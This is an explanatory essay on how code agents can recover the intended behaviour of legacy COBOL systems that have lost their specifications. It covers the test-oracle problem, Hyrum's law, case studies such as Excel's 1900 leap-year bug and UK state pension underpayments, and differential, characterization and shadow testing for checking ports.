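# Aligning code agents to intent when the original specification is lost

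## What remains of a system's intent when its specification is lost?

A legacy system is an old computer system that an organisation still uses but finds hard to change, often because few people understand it. Banks, tax offices and pension schemes depend on such systems. Their owners now ask code agents (AI models that read, write and run code over many steps with little human direction) to translate the old programs into newer languages, rebuild them or repair them. This work needs a standard of correctness, usually a specification, which states what a program should do and is separate from the program itself. Many legacy systems have lost their specification or have one that is years out of date. An agent must then infer the intent from the code and whatever else survives. The intent is what the people responsible for the system want it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

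### Legacy systems and COBOL

Age is only one reason a system becomes a legacy system. *Contemporary Software Modernization* (Assunção, Marchezan and colleagues, 2024) lists several others: the program's structure decays, its technology becomes obsolete, users' needs change, or the business changes. The paper also notes that these systems hold years of accumulated business knowledge, so an owner cannot simply throw one away and buy another.

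Much of this code is in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), which dates from 1960 and was designed for processing business data (Caballar and Stryker, 2025, *What is COBOL modernization?*, IBM). It runs mainly on mainframes, the large central computers that handle bulk transactions.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise, scored the 69 they named, and picked out the 11 in the worst position (*Information Technology*, 2025). Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. The Treasury's two systems among them ran on COBOL and assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems.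 By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten critical systems that GAO had listed in 2019. In Britain, according to an older figure that Assunção and colleagues cite, £2.3 billion of the government's £4.7 billion yearly IT spending goes on patching up systems, some of them 30 or more years old.

Figures for the private sector are less reliable, and most come from companies with something to sell. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that as much as 70% of the software in Fortune 500 companies is at least two decades old. CIO Dive notes that IBM, which makes mainframes, is the source of the widely repeated claim that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person card payments and 95% of cash machine transactions. Nobody has an exact count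 of COBOL code, and estimates differ by a factor of about four. Planet Mainframe's *PART 2* traces an estimate of over 200 billion lines to the research firm Gartner in the 1990s, and a later one of over 250 billion to vendors and the Open Mainframe Project. *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets* (Woodie, 2022) reports the largest estimate, 775 to 850 billion, from a survey that Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL tools, commissioned from the research group Vanson Bourne. Even the lowest estimate is far more COBOL than its remaining specialists could read.

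### How a specification disappears

Some of the loss happens because people leave. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on information technology, said in the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that the staff who knew how to maintain these systems have often retired or left government. One Treasury system holds taxpayer data that many Internal Revenue Service processes depend on, and National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO's concern about staff attrition there.

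Retirement would matter less if the documentation were good. *Software Aging*, a 1994 lecture by the computer scientist David Parnas, explains why it seldom is. A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows it can find the right place to make a change. Later programmers who don't know the concept make changes that contradict it. Readers then have to know both the original rules and every exception added since. After enough of these changes, the designers no longer understand the program, and the people who changed it never did. Those people also feel that they have no time to update the documents, so each change makes the documents a little less accurate and the next change harder.

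Documents can be poor from the start, too. Parnas observed that when a contract requires documentation, the supplier may hire a technical writer who does not understand the system, and the maintenance programmers ignore the result because it is wrong. Some projects keep both official documentation for the contract and informal notes that people write when a particular problem comes up. Business rules can easily go unrecorded under these conditions. For example, if a regulator changes a threshold and a programmer alters one line to meet the deadline, the manual may keep the old number, leaving the rule in force only in the code.

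The reasons for a system's rules are lost sooner than the rules themselves, because few people record why they chose one design over another. Qt's *When Code Outlives the People Who Wrote It* describes a hardware company that tried to rewrite its chip-testing software from scratch and failed because it could not reconstruct decades of undocumented design decisions in time. The article appears on a software company's own site, but the story comes from a professor, Rainer Koschke, who adds that he badly misjudged the complexity of a codebase he had written himself.

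*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard academic survey of software testing, treats missing or outdated specifications as the normal case. Barr, Harman and colleagues write there that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all". Companies that sell code agents make the same assumption. According to Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), the knowledge that agents are meant to translate now exists only in the code.

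### An example: interest in whole pence

Consider a savings program at an imaginary bank. Every night it multiplies each balance by the yearly interest rate, divides by 365, and cuts the result to whole pence. A balance of £1,400 at 2% earns

£1,400 × 0.02 / 365 = 7.67p a day.

The program pays 7p a day, or £25.55 over a year if the balance stays the same. Rounding to the nearest penny would pay 8p a day, or £29.20. The exact interest is £28.00, so the program underpays this customer by £2.45, while rounding would overpay by £1.20. At 2%, any balance under £182.50 earns less than a penny a day, so the program pays its owner nothing.

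Did the bank mean to do this? In COBOL the calculation could be a single line, and the version that rounds differs from it by one word:

```
COMPUTE DAILY-INTEREST = BALANCE * RATE / 365
COMPUTE DAILY-INTEREST ROUNDED = BALANCE * RATE / 365
```

Without that word, the machine drops the extra digits, according to Micro Focus' *ROUNDED Option*, a page from the manual for one version of the language. Fujitsu's *ROUNDED Phrase* also describes this cutting, called truncation, as the normal behaviour. A programmer told to cut fractions would leave the word out, and so would one who forgot it. Both would have written the first line identically, so an agent cannot tell from that line which of them wrote it.

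The customer contract does not help, because it specifies only that interest is "calculated daily". The program satisfies that wording, but so would a program that rounds, or one that works out 7.67p each day, keeps the fractions, and credits £28.00 at the end of the year.

Cutting digits has been a mistake elsewhere. A Stanford note, *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985), quotes a *Toronto Star* report from November 1983 on the Vancouver Stock Exchange. The exchange calculated its share index to four decimal places and printed three, and its index department cut the last digit when it should have rounded. After 22 months the index stood 574.081 points below the 1,098.892 it should have shown, and the exchange needed consultants to correct it. Nievergelt (2000) used the case in *Mathematics Magazine* to show how small truncation errors grow. The case does not show that the savings program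 has the same fault. A share index is supposed to follow share prices, so anyone with the prices can work out what it should be, whereas a bank can, within the law, choose its own rule for fractions of a penny, including cutting them.

### Four meanings of "what it should do"

The question of what a program should do can be understood in at least four ways, so people who disagree about the savings program may each be right under a different meaning.

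| Meaning | Where to look | In the savings program |
|---|---|---|
| What the authors meant | Their memories, letters, old change requests | Unknown: a decision to cut, or a forgotten word |
| What somebody wrote down | Manuals, contracts, requirements | "Calculated daily" |
| What the code does | The code, and its outputs | Pays 7p |
| What users and the law now require | Customers, managers, current rules | Not settled by the code or the contract |

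Any of these can diverge from the others. Parnas gave a case in which only the last had changed. He said the first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect more. Laws also change. Old COBOL code may fall short of current data privacy rules, as Caballar and Stryker note, even where it does exactly what its authors wanted.

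A single row can also have more than one answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's or user's idea of the right result may differ from another's. For that reason it calls it unreasonable to assume, as much of the research on testing does, that every system has one true standard of correctness, known or unknown. At the bank, the finance department might regard the cut as policy while the complaints department regards it as a fault. The people now responsible for the system have the authority to settle the matter, within the law, but they may never have heard of it.

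### The oracle problem

Programmers normally find mistakes by testing, but a test needs a source of right answers. This source, called the test oracle, decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester has to know from somewhere that 1900 was not a leap year to judge the result. The right answer is easy to find for leap years but hard to find for most real programs, and this difficulty is called the oracle problem.

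The classic version of the problem concerns programs written to find answers that nobody knows. Barr and colleagues credit the description to Elaine Weyuker, who called such programs non-testable. The savings program has a different problem. Anyone with a calculator can get 7.67p, but there is no authority for how to turn that figure into a payment.

Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by exactly this question, asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. They distinguish seven sources of authority, and it is instructive to try them on the savings program:

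- A specification would settle the matter, but the contract is silent on fractions and nothing else survives.
- An independent program for the same task would be useful if the bank had one. A fresh translation of the old code does not count, since it takes its rules from the program under suspicion.
- An earlier version of the program can reveal when the cut appeared, if anyone kept a copy. It may contain the same line.
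- A person can supply the answer, provided that somebody still knows it or has the power to decide it.
- General signs of failure, such as a crash, do not arise. Paying 7p looks perfectly healthy.
- An AI model's own knowledge of how banks usually pay interest yields an opinion about banks in general, with no document behind it.
- The existing code gives an answer for every balance and every rate, immediately.

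When the specification is lost, only the code remains complete, and its correctness is in doubt. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle based on the current code can detect later changes but not existing bugs. This limitation applies to a good deal of current work with AI. Of the 83 studies in their review, 42 described oracles that judge correctness without a specification. Seventeen of the 83 relied mainly on the code or its existing tests, and another 17 on what the model had learned in training.

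Barr and colleagues define *G*, the ground truth, as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and *D* as the oracle that the tester actually has. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*)). Suppose the tester uses the old savings program as *D*. It accepts 7p and rejects 8p. If the bank meant to cut, *D* is correct on both counts. If the bank meant to round, *D* accepts a wrong payment and rejects the right one, so it is neither sound nor complete. The tester sees the same passes and failures in both cases. *G* would distinguish them, but Barr and colleagues point out that nobody can know *G* outside trivial cases.

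Programmers changing a program usually assume that the previous version was right about everything they did not intend to change. Barr and colleagues write this as a rule to use a new oracle for inputs where requirements have changed and keep the old one for all other inputs. The rule works well for a team that knows which requirements have changed. In a legacy system, some changed years ago without any record and others were never implemented correctly, so somebody has to work out which inputs need a new oracle before the rule can be applied.

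### The agent's problem

Anthropic proposes that agents write tests to check that the new code produces the same outputs as the old COBOL, and that the owner's engineers decide whether those tests are enough. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), IBM's reply on the day of Anthropic's post, argues that translating code differs from modernising a platform. IBM has an interest in this argument because of its mainframe business. Translation is the narrower task, but it still requires a choice about the penny.

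If the agent copies the behaviour and pays 7p, but the original programmer had simply forgotten a word, the bank goes on underpaying. The evidence of what was intended also gets worse, because many modern languages would require the agent to write the truncation as an explicit instruction, which the next reader will naturally take for a deliberate decision. If the agent instead rounds, because rounding is more accurate on this balance, but truncation was the rule, the bank pays an extra penny a day on the account. That is £3.65 a year, or £3.65 million across a million accounts like it. The results may also stop matching those of other programs that expect 7p, even if the 7p began as a mistake.

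A real system contains thousands of such lines. An agent that copies them all preserves every error, but correcting the ones that look wrong may break a rule the bank still needs.

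## When does a bug become something to preserve?

A mistake can become worth keeping once enough depends on it. For example, the imaginary bank's ledger and tax certificates rely on the savings program paying 7p. But if the bank owes its customers the extra penny, it should pay them even if changing the ledger is troublesome.

### Hyrum's law

Programmers know the first half of this problem as Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. If a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody who depends on it, whatever the documentation promises. Observable behaviour is anything a user or another program can detect, including outputs, stored data, formats, errors and timing. Feathers quotes the law for APIs (application programming interfaces, the commands through which one program uses another) in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*.

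The law is a rule of thumb from experience, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that one user in 100,000 relies on a particular quirk, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* users relies on it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

That is about 1% for 1,000 users and over 99.99% for a million. The formula ignores how much each user's dependence matters, so an owner cannot use it to decide whether one user's habit justifies keeping a fault for everyone else. Feathers notes that users can force a project to stay compatible against its maintainers' wishes. He also thinks backward compatibility is easier than its reputation suggests, because people complain, usually quickly, when a change breaks something they use.

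### Excel and the year 1900

Excel counts 29 days in February 1900, but the month had 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the error began in Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet program. It made leap years easier for Lotus to handle and harmed almost no date calculations. Microsoft copied the error into Multiplan and then Excel so that its programs could use the same date numbers as Lotus.

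Excel stores a date as a count of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. The false leap day pushes every later date up by one:

| Stored number | Date in Excel | Date if Microsoft removed the false day |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 28 February 1900 | 28 February 1900 |
| 60 | 29 February 1900 | 1 March 1900 |
| 61 | 1 March 1900 | 2 March 1900 |
| 46,023 | 1 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 |

If Microsoft corrected Excel's calendar and left existing files alone, an invoice due on 1 January 2026 would appear as due on 2 January. Excel could convert the stored numbers as it opened each file, but Microsoft has no way to convert the copies already held in other companies' programs. Leaving the error in place does much less harm. Excel gives the wrong weekday for dates in January and February 1900, and it counts one day too many in any period that spans the end of February 1900. Microsoft has decided that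 a correction would do more harm than good.

Nobody disputes the right answer here, and anyone can look it up. Microsoft knows the behaviour is wrong and keeps it anyway, so identifying a bug is not enough to decide what to do about it.

### Ubuntu's date command

Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, had the opposite problem in October 2025. Its 25.10 release included a rewrite, in the programming language Rust, of basic commands that other programs call often. One of these, `date`, normally prints the current time, but `date -r` followed by a file name should print the time that file last changed. The new version printed the current time in both cases.

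Ubuntu's automatic updates depended on that option. A daily script checks the age of a marker file to see whether enough time has passed since the last update. Rainer-Harbach (2025) explained in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* that the age now always came out as zero, so the updates never ran. OSTechNix found that the new command accepted `-r` but had no code connected to it. If the command had rejected `-r` as unknown, the script would at least have produced an error. It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System* adds that the fault also affected backups, which led one user to report it.

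The programmers soon fixed the command, but automatic updates had stopped, so Rainer-Harbach asked how the affected machines would receive the fix. Ubuntu published a command for owners to run by hand, and listed desktops, servers, cloud machines and container images (packaged software environments) among the systems at risk.

An unintended change like this, in a new version that runs without error, is called drift. The case supports comparing old and new behaviour closely, but it does little to support preserving bugs, because `-r` was a proper feature that the old command handled correctly. Whether a team worked from the manual or copied the old program, it should have included the option. The case also weakens Feathers' point about complaints, because a machine that has silently stopped updating looks much like one with no updates to install.

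### The state pension

Continuing existing practice in Britain's state pension left people without money they were legally entitled to. For people who reached pension age before April 2016, the Department for Work and Pensions often failed to make increases that were due when a spouse retired, a spouse died, or the pensioner turned 80. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reported an estimate of 134,000 underpaid pensioners and a bill of £1,053 million, or about £8,900 for each person the department expected to trace. The earliest error found by then dated from 1985. About 90% of people claiming the affected types of pension are women.

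The increases depended on a caseworker seeing that a claim would need attention later and setting a prompt by hand in the computer, and on somebody acting on that prompt when it came due, perhaps years later. The department's own analysis found that caseworkers sometimes failed to do so, and that the department had prioritised new claims over the waiting prompts.

The department's checks missed the pattern too. From 2009 they focused on recent events in a case, such as a change of address, rather than on whether the whole payment was right. Yearly sampling for fraud and error also missed it, because the sums were small relative to total spending. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) that official error accounted for underpayments of 0.3%, about £310 million in a budget of £101.2 billion. Few pensioners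 could have complained, because a payment that arrives on time every month gives no sign that it is too small. The department began to investigate in 2020, after Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and the journalist Tanya Jefferies brought it examples.

Sources differ on how far the old computers were to blame for the underpayments. Computer Weekly's *Legacy, unautomated IT was root cause of human error in pensions underpayment* treats them as central, describing how staff copied figures by hand between the tax authority's National Insurance records, a payment system from 1988 and a case-record system from 2006. The National Audit Office was more guarded. It attributed the underpayments to repeated human error, some of it almost inevitable given the complex rules and the amount of manual work. Schofield said that in some cases he had looked at, somebody had not entered the right data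 at the right moment, and the 1988 system itself had not failed. In a letter to a fellow peer, the minister Sherlock (2025) likewise blamed prompts that staff had not created or had not acted on.

Schofield and Sherlock were speaking for the department, but the auditors' account agrees with theirs, and none of them describes the 1988 program miscalculating from correct data. The MPs were harsher about the system as a whole. According to Pensions Age's *DWP under scrutiny over 'shameful shambles' on state pension underpayments*, they found it "not fit for purpose" and called the lack of safeguards against its known weaknesses a fundamental control failure. The system's design seems more at fault than its arithmetic, because it relied on someone remembering to carry out a legal duty. The department's managers also deserve some blame for the delay in acting on the prompts.

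A port of the 1988 program to another language or platform could match the original on every input while the department went on underpaying the same people. To find the errors, the department had to compare its records with the law. One scan Schofield proposed would list everyone over 80 with a pension of less than £82.40 a week. A caseworker would then check whether each person had lived in the country for ten of the previous 20 years, as the rules required.

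By March 2025 the correction exercise had found 130,948 underpayments, totalling £804.7 million, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *State Pension underpayments* (2025). Its figures imply that 37% of the over-80 cases and only 11% of the widowed cases that staff reviewed were underpaid, so most people the scans picked out had been paid correctly. The rules were hard to apply even for staff assigned to the task. The National Audit Office found that they made new errors in the first months of the exercise, for the same reasons as the original errors.

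Bad data caused a separate group of underpayments. Many Child Benefit claim forms from before 2000 lacked a National Insurance number, so some parents and carers never received the pension credits due to them. Pensions Age's *DWP identifies over 12,000 state pension HRP underpayments* puts the arrears at about £104 million by March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department still underpaid state pensions by 0.3%, or £390 million, in the latest financial year. Errors in National Insurance records were the largest cause.

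### Five positions on old behaviour

The people who replace legacy systems disagree about how much of the old behaviour to carry over.

One camp would make a bug-for-bug port, which reproduces the old program's mistakes, and improve it later. If the team changes nothing on purpose, every difference between the two programs is a fault in the port, and nobody has to argue about which output is better. American Express has followed a similar method that puts parity, or identical behaviour, first. Modern Analyst's *Delivering Success When Replacing a Software System* gives a more practical reason to postpone improvements, which is that many replacement projects have collapsed because people kept adding to them. It advises a stable first release that lets users do their jobs, though it would also drop functions that nobody needs. But the postponed improvements may never be made. Excel's false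 leap day has outlived Lotus 1-2-3, and every new file makes it harder to remove. Postponement is also hard to defend when the behaviour is unlawful, since pensioners would keep losing money until the port was finished.

Another approach, called specification recovery, is to recover the rules first and build a new system from them. The rules are drawn from code, data, records and users, and some teams now have code agents write the specification before any new code. The recovery has to include the system's history. *The Repair/Replace Heuristic for Legacy Software* (Verraes, 2016) recommends asking what a system was like before, whether it met its goals, and whether its purpose or constraints have changed since. A system may have been well designed for a business that no longer exists, and a team that knows this can leave out the obsolete parts.

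Schofield cited the newer state pension, for people who reached pension age from April 2016, as a successful case of building from scratch. The department wrote software for a policy that the government had already simplified, and about 60% of new claims now go through without human intervention. But a team recovering somebody else's rules cannot simplify them first, and the older pensioners remained on the old system. Verraes also quotes a maxim, usually credited to the writer John Gall, that complex systems that work have grown out of simple ones that worked, and that complex systems designed from scratch never work. "Never" is too strong, but a new design does lose years of small corrections. And if the code is the main source, its mistakes may end up in the new specification as rules, as "cut interest to whole pence" would if a team worked from the savings program.

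That risk is a reason to treat law, contract and policy as the authority and old behaviour only as evidence. Courts already take this view of government practice, however long-standing. When the department moved people from older benefits to employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, it reused the information they had given years earlier. A court ruled that it should have treated each move as a new claim, and Schofield told MPs that staff had to go back through the cases. But laws and contracts leave a great deal open. The savings contract, for example, says only "calculated daily". Even where the pension rules were explicit, the National Audit Office found that only a small group of specialists fully understood them. An agent that misread such a rule could break a payment that had been correct for 30 years.

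Cartwright, Horn and Lewis (2024), consultants at Thoughtworks, object to parity as a goal in *Patterns of Legacy Displacement*. They describe an organisation that went through a series of modernisation programmes, each lasting three to five years, without retiring any of its old systems. After several failures, its leaders chose parity because it seemed less risky. Just agreeing on what the existing systems did took a huge effort and led to a plan to switch everything over at once. Parity can also preserve limitations that nobody wanted. At one airline, check-in staff who made a mistake had to start again, and connecting flights needed a separate procedure because the airline had not originally offered them.

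Thoughtworks' *Legacy migration feature parity* (2020) adds that users never touch many old features, and repeats a 2014 estimate by the research firm Standish Group that half are never used. That estimate is old and covers software in general, so it is weak evidence about any particular bank. Cartwright and colleagues draw their evidence from their own clients, and they blame leadership and how the programmes were organised as much as feature parity.

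Deciding what to leave out is hard. Microsoft's *Feature Parity vs. Scenario Parity* warns that users combine features into ways of working that no feature list records. Heavy use doesn't prove that a feature is needed, either. Cartwright and colleagues found a team that ordered stock using a database on its managers' computer, exporting and importing data a few times a week. Usage records would have shown a popular export feature, but the team lacked a main system that could handle its suppliers' newer practices. A rarely used feature may still be needed, as with the pension increase at 80, which happens once in a lifetime. Microsoft's *Windows Confidential* reports that when a redesign leaves out an old feature, there is often a huge outcry from people who were attached to it.

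The remaining option is to leave the old system where it is, or replace it one piece at a time. Schofield called moving millions of pension records to a modern system "incredibly complex and very risky", and said that banks were in the same position. Martin Fowler's *Strangler Fig* recommends gradual replacement, so that an organisation can spend money and see results in small steps. The old and new systems then run side by side for a long time, and Microsoft's guidance on the same method notes that clients have to keep track of which version has which feature. Each new piece must also work with old ones that may expect 7p, so the organisation still has to decide what to preserve, piece by piece. Waiting can also do harm. The department left the 1988 system in place and added another on top of it in the mid-2000s, while the underpayments went on accumulating.

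### Four classes of old behaviour

The two sides disagree largely because they have different kinds of behaviour in mind. Bug-for-bug porting suits Excel's calendar but would have been indefensible for the pension increases. The case against parity is strongest for features that nobody uses. It is therefore better to classify each behaviour than to choose one policy for a whole system, based mainly on whether anyone relies on the behaviour and whether a law or contract forbids it.

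| Class | What puts a behaviour there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on and lawful | People or programs depend on it, and no law or contract forbids it | Excel's 29 February 1900 |
| Relied on but unlawful | Others depend on it, but it breaks a law or contract | State pensions paid without an increase that was due |
| Harmless accident | It occurs in live use, but nobody depends on it and it denies nobody anything they are due | A nightly report that happens to list accounts in the order the bank opened them |
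| Unused | Nothing in live use triggers it any more | A screen for a type of account that the bank has closed |

An unlawful behaviour that nobody relies on is an ordinary bug, and the owner can simply correct it. The pension errors were different because other payments had come to depend on them. The Department for Work and Pensions notes that some underpaid pensioners had therefore received too much of another benefit, such as Pension Credit, which tops up low incomes. Correcting the pension meant recalculating the other benefit too, and some people turned out to have lost nothing overall.

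The last two classes are the easiest to get wrong because they rest on a lack of evidence. By Hyrum's law, the more people read that nightly report, the more likely it is that someone depends on the order of its accounts. A feature may look unused because it runs only at the end of a tax year. Behaviours also change class over time, for example when a new law forbids a practice or somebody writes a program that reads the nightly report.

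None of the four classes depends on what the original programmer meant, so the bank can classify the 7p without knowing that. The contract permits the 7p. If the ledger depends on that amount, the behaviour is lawful and relied on. If nothing depends on it, the 7p is a legally harmless accident, and the bank is free to pay its customers the extra penny. To find out which, an agent would have to look at the programs that read the payment.

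## How can tests show that new code behaves like the old?

Suppose the bank decides to keep the 7p, because its ledger depends on that amount, and asks an agent to port the savings program from COBOL to Java. It must then check that the Java version pays the same amounts. The old program can serve as the test oracle, since the bank only needs to know whether the two programs agree. Testers can run both on as many inputs as time and computing power allow, but the hard part is choosing those inputs and deciding which differences count.

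### Characterization tests

A characterization test records what existing code does on one input, without judging whether the result is right. In *Characterization Testing*, the programmer Michael Feathers demonstrates the method on a short function that seems to strip web-page tags out of text. He writes a test with a deliberately wrong expected result, runs it on the words "plain text", and reads the real result in the failure message. He then copies that result into the test, which will now fail if anyone changes that behaviour. For the savings program, a programmer might write a test that expects 0p on £1,400 at 2%, see that the program pays 7p, and change the expected result to 7p.

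The function returns nothing for the input "<>". Feathers thinks that whether this is a bug depends on the context, and he would keep the test until somebody decides. Working through his code by hand shows that the function also shortens "a < b / c" to "a ", because it treats the less-than sign as the start of a tag. This is more likely to be a bug, but a characterization test would record it too.

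Feathers writes that when a system goes into production, it becomes in a way "its own specification". Early in his career he fixed a bug, and users complained because they had relied on the bug. In his book on legacy code, excerpted in *quote characterization tests* (alvarogarcia7, 2016), he goes further, saying that in nearly every legacy system, what the system does matters more than what it should do. That is a sensible rule for a programmer about to edit unfamiliar code, but the unpaid state pension increases show that it is not enough on its own.

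### Differential testing

Each characterization test covers one input, so a set of them covers only what somebody thought to try. Differential testing removes that limit by running two programs on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs. The old program supplies the expected answers as the test runs.

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described differential testing after using it at DIGITAL on C compilers, which turn a programmer's code into machine instructions. He gave several compilers the same machine-generated program and looked for one that behaved differently. Computers could run millions of these tests, and a person had to look only at the few that produced a difference. McKeeman also recommended the method for retiring old software, because it flags every result that disagrees with the old one, whether or not the new result is correct.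 *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that engineers at Google adopted the method because hand-written test cases could not keep pace with billions of lines of code.

To test a port this way, a tester first isolates both programs from everything around them. The savings program reads balances from a database and the date from the computer's clock. If the two versions run on either side of midnight, their results may differ only because the date changed. The tester therefore gives both the same fixed date and starting data, and replaces databases and other outside programs with mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. The tester also restores the starting data before each test so one test cannot affect the next.

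McKeeman sorted his test inputs into seven levels of quality, from random characters up to programs that resembled real ones. Random characters rarely exercised more than the first stage of a compiler, which rejected them. An account record also has to be valid enough to reach the calculation. Real records supply the common cases, and a generator can add extremes such as an empty account or the largest balance the field can hold. McKeeman warned that settings and configuration files are inputs too. His first test with randomly chosen settings revealed a compiler that could not process its own supporting files. For the savings program, the date is an input of this kind, so testing how the port behaves on 29 February requires setting the date as well as the balance.

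Testers usually judge a set of inputs by branch coverage, which is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions, such as "if the balance is below zero", that at least one test has reached. Low coverage is a clear warning, but tests with high coverage can still miss differences in behaviour. For example, the line that calculates the daily interest contains no decision, so a single test covers it completely. If that test uses a balance of £1,460 at 2%, the interest is exactly 8p whether the code truncates or rounds, so the test can't show which it does. *DiffTestGen* (2026), a tool that uses a language model to write tests for changed code, shows a similar gap. Across 463 code changes, its tests covered 90.7% of the changed code on average but exposed a difference in behaviour in only 78.2% of the changes. Some of the other changes may not have altered behaviour.

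After running both programs and comparing the results, somebody has to trace each difference to its cause. McKeeman's system helped by repeatedly deleting parts of a failing test and rerunning it for as long as the difference persisted. It could cut a generated program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, though this often took 10,000 or more compilations. A fault keeps producing the same difference until somebody fixes it, so a thousand mismatches may have a single cause. The fault may lie in the port, a mock, the comparison rule, or the old program.

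### What counts as a difference

McKeeman was not interested in rounding errors, so he made his test programs print decimal numbers to only a few significant digits. A bank that copied this rule would throw away the evidence it needed most. Each of the following pairs would also pass as equal under a rule that sounds reasonable:

| Output | Old program | Port | Rule that hides the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
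| The number 7 in packed decimal | Bytes `00 7C` | Bytes `00 7F` | Compare numbers, not bytes |
| The number 7 in a five-digit field | `00007` | `7` | Ignore leading zeros |
| Three account codes in order | `a1`, `A1`, `71` | `71`, `A1`, `a1` | Sort both lists before comparing |

Packed decimal is a mainframe format that fits two digits into each byte and uses the last half-byte for the sign. C marks a positive number and F an unsigned one, so both versions in the table mean 7. The difference is harmless if every later program converts the bytes to a number, but a program that compares raw bytes would fail to match the two records. Packed decimal also stores pounds and pence exactly, which the binary fractions built into most modern languages cannot do. In Java, 1.15 × 100 comes out as 114.99999999999999 with those fractions, and dropping the decimal part turns £1.15 into 114p. A comparison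 that allowed differences of a penny would miss this error.

Widths matter because a COBOL field has a fixed size. If a program moves 123,456 into a five-digit field, the field normally keeps 23,456, while a Java integer would keep all six digits. Files also depend on widths. For example, each line might hold an eight-character account number, five digits of interest and a three-character branch code. If the port writes `7` for the interest instead of `00007`, a program that reads the branch code from characters 14 to 16 will get the wrong characters.

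The sort order changes because IBM mainframes use a character code called EBCDIC, which places lowercase letters before capitals and capitals before digits. Most other computers use codes based on ASCII, which has the opposite order. This difference can change a program's decisions as well as the order of its lists. For example, the COBOL condition `IF ACCOUNT-TYPE > "Z"` is true for account type "7" on the mainframe and false on a machine that uses ASCII.

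A cautious tester starts by requiring the old and new outputs to match byte for byte, then allows exceptions one at a time and records the reason for each. An exception is safe only if nobody relies on the detail it ignores. This is worth checking because, with enough users, someone is likely to depend on any observable behavior of a system (Hyrum's law).

### Filtering out random differences

Two copies of the same program can also give different replies to the same request, because a reply may contain the current time, a random number, or data that changed between calls. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) introduces a tool that measures this noise. The tool sends each request to one copy of the new code and two copies of the old, then compares how often the new code's reply differs from the first old copy's with how often the two old copies' replies differ from each other. If a reply contains a random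 yes or no, both rates are about 50%, so Diffy ignores that part of the reply. If an interest payment differs between new and old on 2% of requests, and never between the two old copies, the new code probably caused the difference.

This filter can miss real changes. If a port replaces the random yes or no with a constant yes, it will disagree with the first old copy half the time, just as the second old copy does, so Diffy will ignore the change. Where possible, it is safer to remove the noise at its source by giving both programs the same clock and the same random numbers. This often works for overnight COBOL programs, which usually produce the same output every time if the date and files are fixed. Web services are harder to control. The testing framework in QCon's *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix* sends pairs of identical requests to two versions and uses several techniques to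 filter out noise.

### Replay and parallel running

Real inputs contain combinations that no tester would invent. In a replay, testers record real inputs and run them through both programs later, as often as they like. Shadow testing copies requests to the new version as they arrive. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* explains that this leaves users unaffected. In parallel running, the owner operates the whole old and new systems side by side on live work before switching over.

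GitHub, a site where programmers store and combine code, built a tool for such comparisons and released it as *Scientist* (2015). The tool runs both the old and new code, returns only the old result to the user, and records any mismatch. *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how GitHub used the tool to replace its code for merging two versions of a project. The company began with 1% of requests and raised the share as it fixed the mismatches.

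Most of the early mismatches occurred because the old code ran out of time on merges that the new code could finish. Others occurred because the old and new code timestamped their merges at slightly different moments, until a programmer passed both the same time. One came from a bug in the new code, which lacked a step for finding the common ancestor of two versions.

Two mismatches came from bugs in the old code. In one, the old code accepted a merge of a file with 768 conflicts. It reported the number of conflicts as a value that could only range from 0 to 255, so 768, a multiple of 256, became zero. The merged file still contained conflict markers and was unusable. GitHub fixed both bugs in the old program rather than reproduce them in the new one. After four days of fixes, the two versions ran on every request for 24 hours without a mismatch. GitHub compared tens of millions of merges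 over the whole experiment.

Payments are harder to run in parallel than merges, because the new system must not pay anybody twice. The owner has to give it a separate copy of the accounts, and the two copies may stop matching. If a port pays 8p on Monday instead of 7p, its balance is a penny too high on Tuesday, so one fault can produce a mismatch every day afterwards. Resetting the new accounts to the old balances each night makes the daily faults easier to see but hides errors that build up slowly, so an owner may want to try both. Parallel running takes money and time, and some of the failed projects in later sections skipped it. It also tests only the events that occur while it lasts.

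### The Locksmith Loop

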